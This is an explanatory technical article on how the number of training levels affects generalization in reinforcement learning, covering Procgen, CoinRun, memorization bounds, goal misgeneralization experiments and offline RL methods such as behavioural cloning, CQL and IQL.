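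Nobody can run the same test on standard Procgen, because its generators accept only a seed. A method can use another seed, but it can't specify the position of a platform or blend two mazes. Garcin and colleagues chose MiniGrid for this reason. The autoencoder also learns only from the original levels. If none of the 512 had included lava, blending them would have given the agent no practice at avoiding it.

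## Why more levels help, and what they cannot fix

Regularization, replay and generated levels are all meant to make agents rely less on memorized levels. Adding real levels does this more directly, as a small made-up game illustrates.

### Accidental cues and shared rules

Every level of the game has two doors, with a coin behind one. A small lamp always hangs above the correct door, so an agent that follows the lamp wins every time. The generator can also add any of 100 background details that have nothing to do with the coin, such as a dark sky or a brick floor. Each detail appears in half of all levels, independently of the others.

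Suppose an agent trains on four levels. The sky might happen to be dark whenever the coin is on the left and light whenever it is on the right. The chance that a given detail predicts the correct door in all N training levels is

2 × (1/2)^N

where the 2 is there because the detail could go with either door. For four levels the chance is 1/8, so on average 12 or 13 of the 100 details work as well as the lamp. Nothing in the training reward favours the lamp over these details, and a dark sky takes up much more of the image. With ten levels, the expected number of misleading details falls to 0.2, and with 20 it falls to 0.0002.

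The agent could still memorize each level by its particular combination of details, but it would have to learn a separate fact for every level, whereas the lamp rule is a single fact however many levels there are. Training on each level also moves the network's weights towards the lamp rule, while the updates towards any one background detail mostly cancel out. As N grows, the lamp rule therefore becomes easier to learn than memorizing every level, and it earns the same reward.

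CoinRun requires thousands of training levels rather than 20, probably because its images contain far more details, networks can combine those details in many ways, and the useful rules are harder to learn than "follow the lamp".

### Memorization in trained agents

Recognizing a level can also earn an agent more reward, as remembering routes does in mazes. Bertran and colleagues compare this to speed-running, in which players memorize a level to finish it as fast as possible. An agent that recognizes a CoinRun level can take a running jump where the landing spot has no hazard. On an unfamiliar level, the same jump might land on one. Bertran and colleagues prove that a policy that ignores which level it is in can earn less on the training levels than one that uses this information.

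Their measurements fit this account. On the training levels, agents trained on unlimited levels took 4.7 timesteps longer to reach the coin than ordinary agents trained on 500 levels, in episodes that averaged 45 to 50 timesteps. On new levels, the difference was only 1.5 timesteps. Both differences varied widely from level to level, so this evidence is only suggestive.

In *DRED*, Garcin and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could identify the current level from a PPO agent's internal representation of a single image. The agents had been trained on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Agents whose representations held more information about the level tended to have larger generalization gaps, with a correlation of 0.6 across games and ways of choosing training levels.

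Some of this information may come from the critic, the part of PPO that predicts future reward. The same scene can lead to more reward in one level than in another, so the critic can predict future reward perfectly on the training levels only if it can tell them apart. The critic usually shares most of its network with the actor, the part that chooses actions. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) tested separate networks for the two parts in Procgen. The actor's representation held 20% less information about the level than the shared network's did, and the critic's held 35% more.

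An agent that generalizes perfectly may still carry some information about which level it is in. In an example from the same paper, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and rejects the defective ones. Some levels have more defective parts than others, so even a perfect inspector's decisions give some information about the level. The classifier's 49% therefore shows that the agents could often tell levels apart, but not how much they relied on that information.

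### A bound on the gap

Garcin and colleagues use a mathematical limit on the generalization gap that Bertran and colleagues adapted from supervised learning:

G(N) ≤ √( 2D² × I(L; π) / N )

G(N) is the gap for N training levels, as before, but measured in discounted return. The other symbols have the following meanings:

- L is the set of training levels.
- π is the policy that the agent learns from L.
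- D sets the scale of the returns. The expected return must always lie between −D/2 and D/2.
- I(L; π) is the mutual information between the training levels and the policy, or how much someone could learn about the training set by studying the policy.

The mutual information of X and Y is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is zero if X and Y are independent. With natural logarithms, both quantities are measured in nats, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

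The bound assumes that the training levels are independent draws from the same distribution as the test levels. It also holds only on average over random training sets, so an unlucky set can produce a larger gap. It does not depend on the training algorithm or the type of network.

In the door game, suppose the return is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Subtracting 0.5 from every return leaves the gap unchanged and puts all returns between −0.5 and 0.5, so D is 1. If the agent always learns the lamp rule, its policy is the same whatever levels it trained on, so the mutual information is zero and therefore the gap is too.

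An agent that memorizes every training level and guesses on new ones has a true gap of 0.5, because it wins all the training levels and half of the new ones. Its policy stores the correct door for each training level, which requires at least 0.69 nats per level. The total information therefore grows in proportion to N and cancels the N in the bound's denominator. The bound stays at 1.18 or more however many levels there are, which is uninformative because no gap in this game can exceed 1.

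The table shows the bound for D = 1 under three assumptions about how the information grows.

| Information in the policy | 100 levels | 1,000 levels | 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 nats | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| √N nats | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.69 nats per level | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The bound shrinks as 1/√N only in the first row, where four times as many levels halve it. This rate therefore requires that the total information the policy retains about its training levels stops growing as levels are added. That is plausible once an agent has switched to shared rules, but the bound does not imply it.

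Even then, the measured gap can follow a different curve from the upper bound, because the bound only limits how large the gap can be. The true gap could be far below it and fall faster, more slowly or in steps. For example, in Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun results, the gap fell by less than a third between 100 and 1,000 levels and by more than nine tenths between 1,000 and 10,000.

Bounds of this type can also be loose. In *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019) derived a tighter bound for supervised learning by measuring the information about each training example separately. They note that earlier bounds are difficult to evaluate in practice.

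This difficulty affects the Procgen measurements. Garcin and colleagues estimated how well the agent's representation identifies which level the agent is playing. That quantity cannot exceed the logarithm of N, which is 5.3 nats for 200 levels. Putting 5.3 nats into the formula would limit the gap in the door game to 0.23, but the memorizing agent's gap is 0.5. The estimate is a useful indicator of memorization, as the correlation of 0.6 suggests, but it cannot replace I(L; π) in the bound.

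A low value also doesn't guarantee good play. When Garcin and colleagues chose training levels specifically to reduce this information, the gap shrank more than with any other strategy they tried, but the test scores were the lowest.

### When the best policy has to hedge

Training on few levels causes another problem besides memorization. An agent can learn everything possible from its training levels and still be unsure how new ones work. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* shows that this uncertainty changes which policy is best.

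The paper's example is a robot that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map that shows the right enclosure, or it can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. With practice, the robot can learn to read the map of every training zoo perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on maps. But in a new zoo, the map is better only if the robot can read more than 95% of new maps correctly. After training on a few zoos it probably can't, so it should look through the windows, even though that was never the best strategy in training. After training on enough zoos, the map becomes the better choice in new zoos too.

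The map contains everything the robot needs, but a robot that cannot read it reliably is in much the same position as one without a map. The task behaves like a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. The paper calls it an epistemic POMDP because the missing information is a gap in the agent's knowledge rather than in what it can see.

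Suppose an imaginary game assigns a probability to every version of the real game that is consistent with the training levels. Each episode uses one version, drawn according to those probabilities, and the agent is not told which. If the probabilities reflect the right prior beliefs, a policy's mean return in the imaginary game equals its expected return at test time, so the best policy for the imaginary game is also the best one for new levels.

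Such a policy generally needs memory to learn from what happens during the episode. Without memory, it may need to choose some actions at random. The paper demonstrates this with a guessing game in which an agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses what it is until it gets it right, losing a point for each mistake. Suppose the agent assigns a new picture a probability of 0.64 of being a shirt and 0.36 of being a coat. If it always guesses "shirt", it will never finish when the picture shows a coat. If it can remember its first guess, it should try "shirt" and then "coat", which loses 0.36 points on average.

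An agent without memory should randomize its guesses. If label i is correct with probability p_i and the agent guesses it with probability q_i, the expected number of guesses is the sum of p_i / q_i over all labels. This sum is smallest when q_i is proportional to √p_i. The square roots here are 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent should guess "shirt" 57% of the time and "coat" 43%, for an average loss of 0.96 points.

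A standard deep Q-network trained on this game kept repeating the same wrong guess. Versions that guessed at random after a mistake, or worked through the labels by elimination, did better on new pictures but scored the same in training, so training scores alone could not have shown which version was best.

PPO's usual entropy bonus makes an agent more random everywhere, even in familiar levels where it doesn't need to hedge. Ideally, an agent would go straight to the exit in mazes like those it knows and explore at random only in unfamiliar ones. The paper proves that a policy whose randomness is unrelated to the agent's uncertainty can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

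LEEP, the paper's method, applies this idea with four linked policies, each trained on a different random sample of the training levels. The combined policy keeps an action available if any of the four favours it. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO fell below random play, but LEEP did not. In Maze, averaging the four policies worked less well than keeping all their favoured actions, which is some evidence that hedging itself helps. However, the paper acknowledges that four policies only crudely approximate the agent's uncertainty.

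### Whether features become easier to interpret

If more levels lead an agent to learn shared rules, its network should contain features that correspond to things that matter in the game, such as saws and coins. *Understanding RL Vision* tested this on the agents trained on 100 to 100,000 CoinRun levels. The researchers extracted eight features from each network and traced how each one affected the network's prediction of success. Two of them independently rated the features without being told the number of training levels. They judged whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the prediction made sense. For example, it would not make sense for a background object to affect the prediction.

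The table gives the percentage of features rated interpretable. Each row summarizes four ratings, from two researchers and two agents.

| Training levels | Mean rating (%) | Lowest and highest rating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4 to 53 |
| 300 | 13 | 6 to 23 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 10 to 21 |
| 3,000 | 35 | 24 to 45 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 54 to 90 |
| 30,000 | 85 | 75 to 90 |
| 100,000 | 84 | 70 to 96 |

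The ratings rose most between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, the same range in which success on new levels rose from 74% to 97%. But the ratings are subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53% of the features interpretable and the other rated 9%. The researchers could also sometimes guess that an agent had trained on few levels, because its prediction of success rose so smoothly. They stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it.

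A separate experiment gives firmer evidence that the network uses these features. Hilton and colleagues edited their main agent's weights to remove the feature that responded to saws. The share of levels in which the agent died from saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure barely changed. When they instead made the saws invisible to the unedited agent, it died from them more often, in 32.2% of levels, so the network must have had ways to detect saws besides the feature they removed.

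Hilton and colleagues propose a "diversity hypothesis", which says that interpretable features tend to appear where, and only where, the training data vary enough. CoinRun's generator varies the arrangement of objects, and the clearest features were in the layer that detects objects. The artwork varies much less, and the network's early layers seemed mostly to memorize particular combinations of colours. But the researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Their ratings show that interpretability and generalization improved together in one game, but not that one caused the other.

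### The moved coin

Adding levels exposes accidental cues because those cues eventually stop matching the correct choice, but it cannot expose a cue that the generator builds into every level. If the correct door in the invented game were always blue as well as lit, we could not tell whether an agent had learned to follow the lamp or the colour, however many levels it played.

CoinRun has a cue like this, since its generator always puts the coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of Procgen's version for 200M timesteps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents kept their skills but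 used them to pursue the wrong goal.

To find out what the agents were pursuing, the researchers let them pass through the wall at the end of the level. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, and its predictions did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. Although both had trained on the same reward for reaching the coin, the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the end wall.

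The success rate can hide this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. That might look like partial success, but a simple script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. The extra 3.6 points could come from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. (Several of the researchers work for a company that was presenting its own remedy, but this comparison does not depend on it.)

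When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and higher percentages helped further. Those levels, 2,000 out of 100,000, were the ones in which getting the coin was different from going right. The researchers did not test smaller percentages, so less than 2% might also help.

Varying an object's position across only part of the level can be enough. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could collect coins anywhere. Agents needed more variation in Maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, and the agents went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a larger region around the corner helped, but agents kept using its usual location as a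 guide until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested smaller shares of varied levels in three grid-world games. They generated new levels for every round of PPO training, so N was effectively unlimited. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, agents reliably went for the cheese instead of the corner only once the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The threshold was about 1% in a second game, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, and about 10% in a third, with keys and chests.

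Rare exceptions have little effect on training because they contribute little to the average return. If the cheese is away from the corner in 0.1% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the maximum return, and PPO may never correct such a small loss. Generating more levels in the same proportions does not increase this loss.

Choosing training levels differently can teach the agent to pursue the cheese when adding more levels does not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that replay levels with high regret, meaning levels where the agent earns much less than it could. A level in which the agent ignores the cheese has high regret, so it is replayed more often. In the corner game, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels placed the cheese away from the corner, and some worked with fewer. But replay can only repeat levels that have already appeared,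 so it cannot help if the generator never moves the cheese. A method that also edited levels succeeded without any such levels to start from, but only when its edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

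## Learning from recorded play: level count in offline reinforcement learning

Nearly all the agents described so far learned by playing. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded play. Each recorded timestep holds an observation, the action some other player took, the reward, and whether the episode ended. Mediratta and colleagues motivate this approach with fields such as healthcare and driving, where learning by trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Anyone collecting recordings has to decide whether to record a few levels at length or many levels briefly, a choice the researchers examine in experiments with Procgen.

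### Two kinds of unfamiliarity

An agent trained on recordings can fail even on a level it has seen. Suppose the recorded player always jumps a chasm from the edge. A network that copies this player may jump slightly early and land on a ledge that appears in none of the recordings. A PPO agent would land there many times during training and learn to climb out, but an offline agent can't practice this because it trains only on the recordings.

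Methods that estimate the value of actions have a further problem. Q-learning moves its estimate for a recorded action towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state, and the maximum runs over all possible next actions a′. Most of those actions may be missing from the recordings. Imagine that all 15 actions are truly worth 5, that the recordings show only one of them, and that each of the other 14 estimates is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one of them is almost certainly too high, so the maximum is 6 and not 5. An online agent would try the overrated action and correct its estimate. An offline agent keeps the error and passes it on to earlier states.

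In a new level, the agent also faces unfamiliar scenes from the first timestep, even if it makes no mistakes. A safety rule such as "avoid actions that the recorded player never took here" is hard to apply where the recorded player has never been.

### The Procgen recordings and the six methods

Mediratta and colleagues trained PPO on 200 easy-mode levels of each game for 25M timesteps, then recorded 1M timesteps of the finished agent's play on those levels. They called this the expert dataset, although the agents did not always play well (in Leaper, the average score was 2.71 out of 10). For a mixed dataset, they combined equal amounts of play from the finished agent and from an earlier version that scored half as much.

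The agents themselves played the 50 levels used for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, so this selection was not strictly offline. The test levels started at seed 250. The researchers compared six methods:

- Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the recorded action from the current image.
- The behavioural cloning transformer makes the same prediction from a sequence of recent observations and actions.
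- The decision transformer also receives the return still to come in the episode, so at test time the researchers can ask it for a high one.
- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) estimates action values but chooses only among actions that the recorded player was likely to take.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty that holds down its value estimates, to counter overestimation.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates how good the best recorded actions are without ever evaluating unrecorded ones.

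Cloning is the simplest of the six. For a batch B of recorded states s and actions a, it minimizes

−(1/|B|) × Σ ln π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability the network gives to the recorded action. The reward does not appear in this formula, so cloning copies bad moves as readily as good ones. The last three methods, usually called offline reinforcement learning methods in the narrow sense, use the reward to tell good moves from bad. One would therefore expect them to do better than cloning on mixed data.

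### Cloning wins on new levels

The table shows mean normalized returns over the sixteen games, calculated from the per-game averages that Mediratta and colleagues published. The gaps were calculated before rounding.

| Method | Expert data: training levels | Expert data: new levels | Gap | Mixed data: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Cloning transformer | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
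| Decision transformer | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| BCQ | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| CQL | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| IQL | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With both expert and mixed data, behavioral cloning scored more than twice as high on new levels as any other method. CQL had the smallest gap between training and new levels, but only because it played the training levels badly. The main problem for the value-based methods was learning 200 training levels at once, rather than generalizing to new ones.

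The transformers did much better on the training levels but lost most of that skill on new ones. In Miner, the decision transformer's score fell from 11.42 to 1.47, close to the 1.17 Keshari measured for random play, while cloning's score fell only from 12.36 to 7.85. Seeing earlier timesteps may have helped the transformers recognize training levels, as memory did for some of the maze agents, but the study did not test this.

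With expert data, cloning had the best score on new levels in 12 of the 16 games. Value-based methods won in the other four (BigFish, BossFight, FruitBot and StarPilot), and they won the same four with mixed data. In BossFight with expert data, CQL scored 8.13 and cloning scored 5.87. In all four games the player mostly reacts to nearby objects and does not have to find a route, which might make values easier to estimate.

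Heist is at the other extreme, with none of the six methods reaching the 3.15 that random play scores. Cloning came closest, with 2.42. The value-based methods scored about 0.5, much like Keshari's greedy PPO agents, so they may also have got stuck repeating failed moves.

On average, all six methods did worse than online PPO on both training and new levels. The recorded play averages 0.55 on the training levels, slightly above cloning's 0.51. For new levels, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reports 0.33 for its own PPO runs under the easy-mode protocol, compared with cloning's 0.24. PPO had more data, however, learning from 25M timesteps while the offline agents learned from 1M. Its training data also included all the mistakes it made while learning, whereas the expert dataset contains only the finished agent's play.

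Including those mistakes in the data did not help, however. Mediratta and colleagues also sampled up to 10M timesteps from the log of PPO's entire training run. All six methods trained on this data had normalized scores near or below zero, even on the training levels. PPO had learned to play from the same experience, but it had received that experience in order and could test each change to its policy.

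### The same methods on a single level

To check that they had implemented the methods correctly, Mediratta and colleagues also trained and tested agents on one level at a time, using 100,000 recorded episodes. On the level with seed 40, most methods did about as well as PPO in most games when trained on expert play. With mixed data, the value-based methods matched or beat cloning in most games, as earlier research on single environments had found. On the level with seed 1, the value-based methods roughly matched or beat cloning in nine of the sixteen games and did clearly better in some, including BigFish and Heist.

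The ranking thus depends on the number of levels. Using the reward helps with one level and mixed data, but cloning does better on average with 200 levels. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the value-based methods avoid actions missing from the recordings too strictly, so they choose poor actions in unfamiliar states, while cloning can copy what the player did in the most similar recorded state. This could explain the results on new levels, but not why the value-based methods also fell behind on the 200 training levels, where the recordings do show suitable actions.

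### From 200 to 100,000 recorded levels

In their main experiment on level count, Mediratta and colleagues kept the dataset at 1M timesteps and recorded play from 200, 400, 800, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 levels. For each game and level count, they trained a new PPO agent on those levels for 25M timesteps, then recorded its play. They trained all six methods on the recordings, with three runs each, and tested the resulting agents on 100 new levels.

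As N grew, every method's training score changed little while its test score rose, so the gap between them shrank. MuZero showed much the same pattern in online training. The researchers published these scores only as plots, so exact scores and gaps are available only for the standard 200-level datasets. The conclusion was the same when they reserved more validation levels at larger N.

The largest training sets probably contained fewer levels than their labels indicate, because 1M timesteps can include an episode from each of 100,000 levels only if episodes average 10 timesteps or fewer. The last column below estimates how many different levels a dataset would contain if each episode used a randomly drawn level and lasted 50 timesteps, roughly the length of a successful CoinRun episode.

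| Levels available (N) | Timesteps per level | Different levels recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,000 | 200 |
| 400 | 2,500 | 400 |
| 800 | 1,250 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 8,600 |
| 100,000 | 10 | about 18,100 |

Under these assumptions, the last step raises N from 10,000 to 100,000 but only about doubles the number of levels that appear in the recordings. In games with longer episodes, the increase would be even smaller. A plateau over this step would therefore be weak evidence that more variety doesn't help.

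The agent that produced the recordings also changed with N. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels has probably memorized parts of them, so its recordings include moves that make sense only with knowledge of what comes next. An agent trained on 100,000 levels has to rely on what is on screen, so its play is more useful for a network to copy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recordings rather than more levels. To separate the two effects, researchers could train one PPO agent on unlimited levels and record that same agent on 200, 1,000 or 10,000 of them.

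### More recordings of the same levels

The companion experiment kept N at 200 and increased the expert dataset from 1M to 5M and then 10M timesteps. Training and test scores both rose slightly, and the gap hardly moved for any of the six methods. (The researchers stopped training on the larger datasets after three passes, whereas training on 1M timesteps ended when the validation score stopped improving, so the training procedure was not quite constant.)

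A third experiment recorded ten episodes per level on 200, 400, 800 and 1,000 levels, so the dataset grew with the number of levels. The generalization gap again shrank somewhat as levels were added, much as it had with 1M timesteps. Mediratta and colleagues concluded that the amount of play per level makes little difference. They stopped at 1,000 levels because larger datasets would not fit on one GPU.

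Both results make sense given how Procgen works. At 50 timesteps per episode, the standard dataset already holds about 100 episodes of each level. Levels have no randomness during play, so further episodes of a level differ only in the recorded agent's choices, and a fully trained agent tends to make similar choices each time. A model trained on more episodes of the same level can therefore still rely on that level's accidental cues, while episodes from other levels may contradict them.

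Mediratta and colleagues also tested three of the methods on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy the product described in an instruction. They varied the number of recorded episodes from 100 to 10,000, and larger datasets also contained more distinct instructions. Scores rose substantially up to about 500 episodes and little after that. More variety can evidently stop helping early, at least when the recorded player is mediocre. The player in this experiment fully succeeded on only 29% of its test instructions.

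### A bound, and a disagreement about cloning

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same contrast in games for teams of agents. In four environments, including a simulated warehouse where robots fetch shelves, they trained on recordings from one to ten hand-chosen tasks, which differed in features such as the layout and the number of robots. Training on several tasks instead of one raised scores on held-out tasks by a factor of 3.2 on average. In the warehouse, adding recordings of the same tasks improved training scores, but test scores levelled off.

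They also derived a bound that helps explain the contrast. Let ε be the most by which the trained agent falls short of the best possible return on any training task, and d the distance from the test task to the nearest training task. Let L limit how fast any policy's return can change with distance. Then

shortfall on the test task ≤ ε + 2 × L × d

The reasoning has three steps. Moving the test task's best policy to the nearest training task lowers its return by at most L × d. On that training task, it can do no better than the task's best policy, which outperforms the trained agent by at most ε. Moving the trained agent to the test task then lowers its return by at most another L × d. More recordings can reduce ε, but they can reduce d only if they come from new tasks.

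The bound assumes that similar tasks give similar returns. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when tasks change abruptly. Mazes are one example, since closing a single gap in a wall can make a good route useless. L would then be very large, and the bound would be too loose to be of much use. They also could not calculate d directly, so they used hand-picked features such as grid size as a proxy.

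Their results on cloning disagree with those from Procgen. The value-based methods generalized better than cloning, especially with recordings of mixed quality. One exception was a version of CQL that got worse as tasks were added in a food-gathering game, where the recordings were mostly of expert play.

Several differences could explain the disagreement. Hidaoui and colleagues recorded players at regular intervals throughout training, rather than at only two stages, and gave each task equal weight in every batch. They also changed how value estimates are fitted, using a method that works better when rewards differ in scale between tasks. All their methods used the same network design with memory, and none had to learn 200 levels from images. Their result shows that cloning does not always have the advantage in offline learning, but it does not show that value-based methods would win in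 Procgen with the same changes.

Enlarging the network from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters in the warehouse also improved both training and test scores. The smaller network's training scores had fallen as tasks were added, which suggests that it was too small to learn them all. Mediratta and colleagues' networks all had about a million parameters, so a larger one might have changed their curves as well.

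### Which levels the recordings cover

Andres and colleagues trained PPO agents that learned from their own play and also imitated recordings, either before that play began or throughout training. The recordings came from an agent that stored its best episodes, up to 10,000 timesteps in total. This is not strictly offline learning, but it let the researchers compare the effects of the recordings' variety and quality.

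In MiniGrid, higher-quality recordings sometimes gave worse results. In a task with a chain of twelve rooms, PPO learned after copying five medium-quality episodes but needed ten high-quality ones. This happened because short solutions earn more reward in these tasks, so the highest-scoring episodes came mostly from easy levels. When Andres and colleagues took one medium-quality and one high-quality episode from each of 20 levels in another MiniGrid task, the two sets gave very similar results.

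The same bias was more extreme in Procgen. In Climber, storing the highest-scoring episodes left recordings from only two to four levels, and PPO agents that first copied these recordings did worse than ordinary PPO. The researchers then stored one episode per level. In Ninja, ordinary PPO failed to solve 50 of its 200 training levels even once in 25M timesteps, while PPO that also copied the new recordings failed on only eight. In Climber, the number fell from five to two. Solving a level once is a weak measure of skill, since random play did so on 137 of the Ninja levels, but the average training return also rose in both games.

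Even recordings of random play, with one episode per level, helped PPO learn much faster in Ninja. In Climber, only recordings from trained agents produced better results than ordinary PPO. The claim that variety matters more than quality therefore has good support in Ninja but weaker support in Climber.

Even with copying, agents needed more levels to generalize well. With 200 Ninja levels, copying cut the timesteps needed to reach a training return of 5 from about 20M to 2M or 3M, but the agents still struggled on new levels. The gap between performance on training levels and new levels narrowed with 1,000 levels.

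Nor do the study's level requirements for Ninja, Climber and MiniGrid apply to offline learning, since all of them come from agents that played for themselves. (The MiniGrid agents also imitated their own best episodes.)

### Practising inside a learned model

An offline agent can get some practice without the real game if a second network learns to imitate it. *Imagined Autocurricula* describes such a system for seven Procgen games. A world model learns to predict the next image from recent images and actions, using 1M timesteps of expert, medium and random play on 200 levels. Other networks predict rewards and when episodes end. The agent starts from a recorded image and plays inside the model for 5 to 22 timesteps. A version of Prioritized Level Replay selects the starting points and episode lengths from which the agent still has the most to learn.

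The table gives mean returns on new levels over three runs. The middle column gives results for agents trained in the same world model with random starting points and lengths.

| Game | Behavioural cloning | Random imagined play | Prioritized imagined play |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.22 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.03 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
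| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

The full method beat the best of cloning and the five other offline methods by 17% to 48%, depending on the game. Random imagined play was little better than cloning except in Maze, so most of the gain came from choosing what to practise. Training on 200 recorded levels can therefore produce a better agent than cloning does, although the Heist score is still below that of random play. Each run took about four days on one GPU.

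Cloning also beat BCQ, CQL and IQL in all seven games here, even though the recordings included random play. This makes it less likely that mixed-quality data alone explains why Hidaoui and colleagues found the opposite. However, the researchers chose these games partly because offline methods had done badly in them before, and the seven include none of the four games in which value-based methods beat cloning. The researchers also used 200 levels throughout, so it is unknown whether imagined practice would still help with recordings from 10,000 levels, where cloning does better.

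## Does the gap follow a predictable curve?

If the gap followed a predictable curve, researchers could avoid a lot of training. They could train agents on 100, 500 and 1,000 levels, fit a curve to the three gaps and work out how many levels would bring the gap down to 2 points. Language model researchers make similar forecasts, because a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow. They usually fit a power law.

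### The test for a power law

If the gap follows a power law in the number of levels, then

G(N) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants. Multiplying N by a given factor then always divides the gap by the same amount. With b = 0.5, four times as many levels halve the gap, and with b = 1, twice as many do. Taking logarithms gives

ln G(N) = ln a − b × ln N

so the curve becomes a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic. Any two measured points give an estimate of b:

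b = ln(G₁ / G₂) / ln(N₂ / N₁)

Apart from noise, this local exponent should be the same along the whole curve.

Cobbe and colleagues published the scores for their CoinRun and RandomMazes sweeps but fitted no curves to them, so the exponents below are calculated here from their averages. For example, Nature-CNN's gap fell from 23.19 points at 1,000 levels to 17.05 at 2,000, so the exponent b is ln(23.19/17.05) / ln 2, or 0.44.

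| Training levels | CoinRun, Nature-CNN | CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN | RandomMazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 500 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| 500 to 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | – | – | 1.1 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | – | – | 2.6 |

All three curves get much steeper as levels are added, so no single power law fits any of them. None of the curves settles at an exponent of 0.5, the rate at which the theoretical bound on the gap can shrink.

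Nature-CNN's curve steepens even when training scores are left out, so the steepening isn't due only to its training score falling as N grew. When the gap is measured as the shortfall from the test score of agents trained on unlimited levels, the exponent rises from 0.1 to 1.3 over the same range.

The zero in the RandomMazes column shows another weakness of predicting the gap, which can stay the same even when agents improve substantially. When the number of training mazes rose from 4,000 to 8,000, the agents' success on new mazes rose by 5.5 points, but their success on the training mazes rose by the same amount.

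### Extrapolating from small training sets

The steepening makes early results a poor guide. The next table takes the gaps at 100, 500 and 1,000 CoinRun levels, fits two kinds of curve to them, and extends each curve to larger training sets. One is a power law. The other is an exponential,

G(N) = a × e^(−N/c)

in which every additional c levels divide the gap by about 2.7. An exponential gives a straight line when only the gap's axis is logarithmic. (All the fits here are least-squares fits to the logarithm of the gap, again calculated from the published averages.)

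| Network and training levels | Power law | Exponential | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-CNN, 4,000 | 19.6 | 7.4 | 11.8 |
| Nature-CNN, 16,000 | 16.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| IMPALA-CNN, 4,000 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| IMPALA-CNN, 16,000 | 4.5 | under 0.001 | 0.3 |

The power law greatly overestimates the gap, and the exponential greatly underestimates it. For Nature-CNN with 16,000 levels, the power law's estimate is nearly ten times the true gap. The error is even larger when the power law is used to estimate how many levels to generate. It predicts that reducing Nature-CNN's gap to 2 points would take about 37 billion levels, almost nine times the number of seeds in CoinRun. The actual number was between 12,000 and 16,000.

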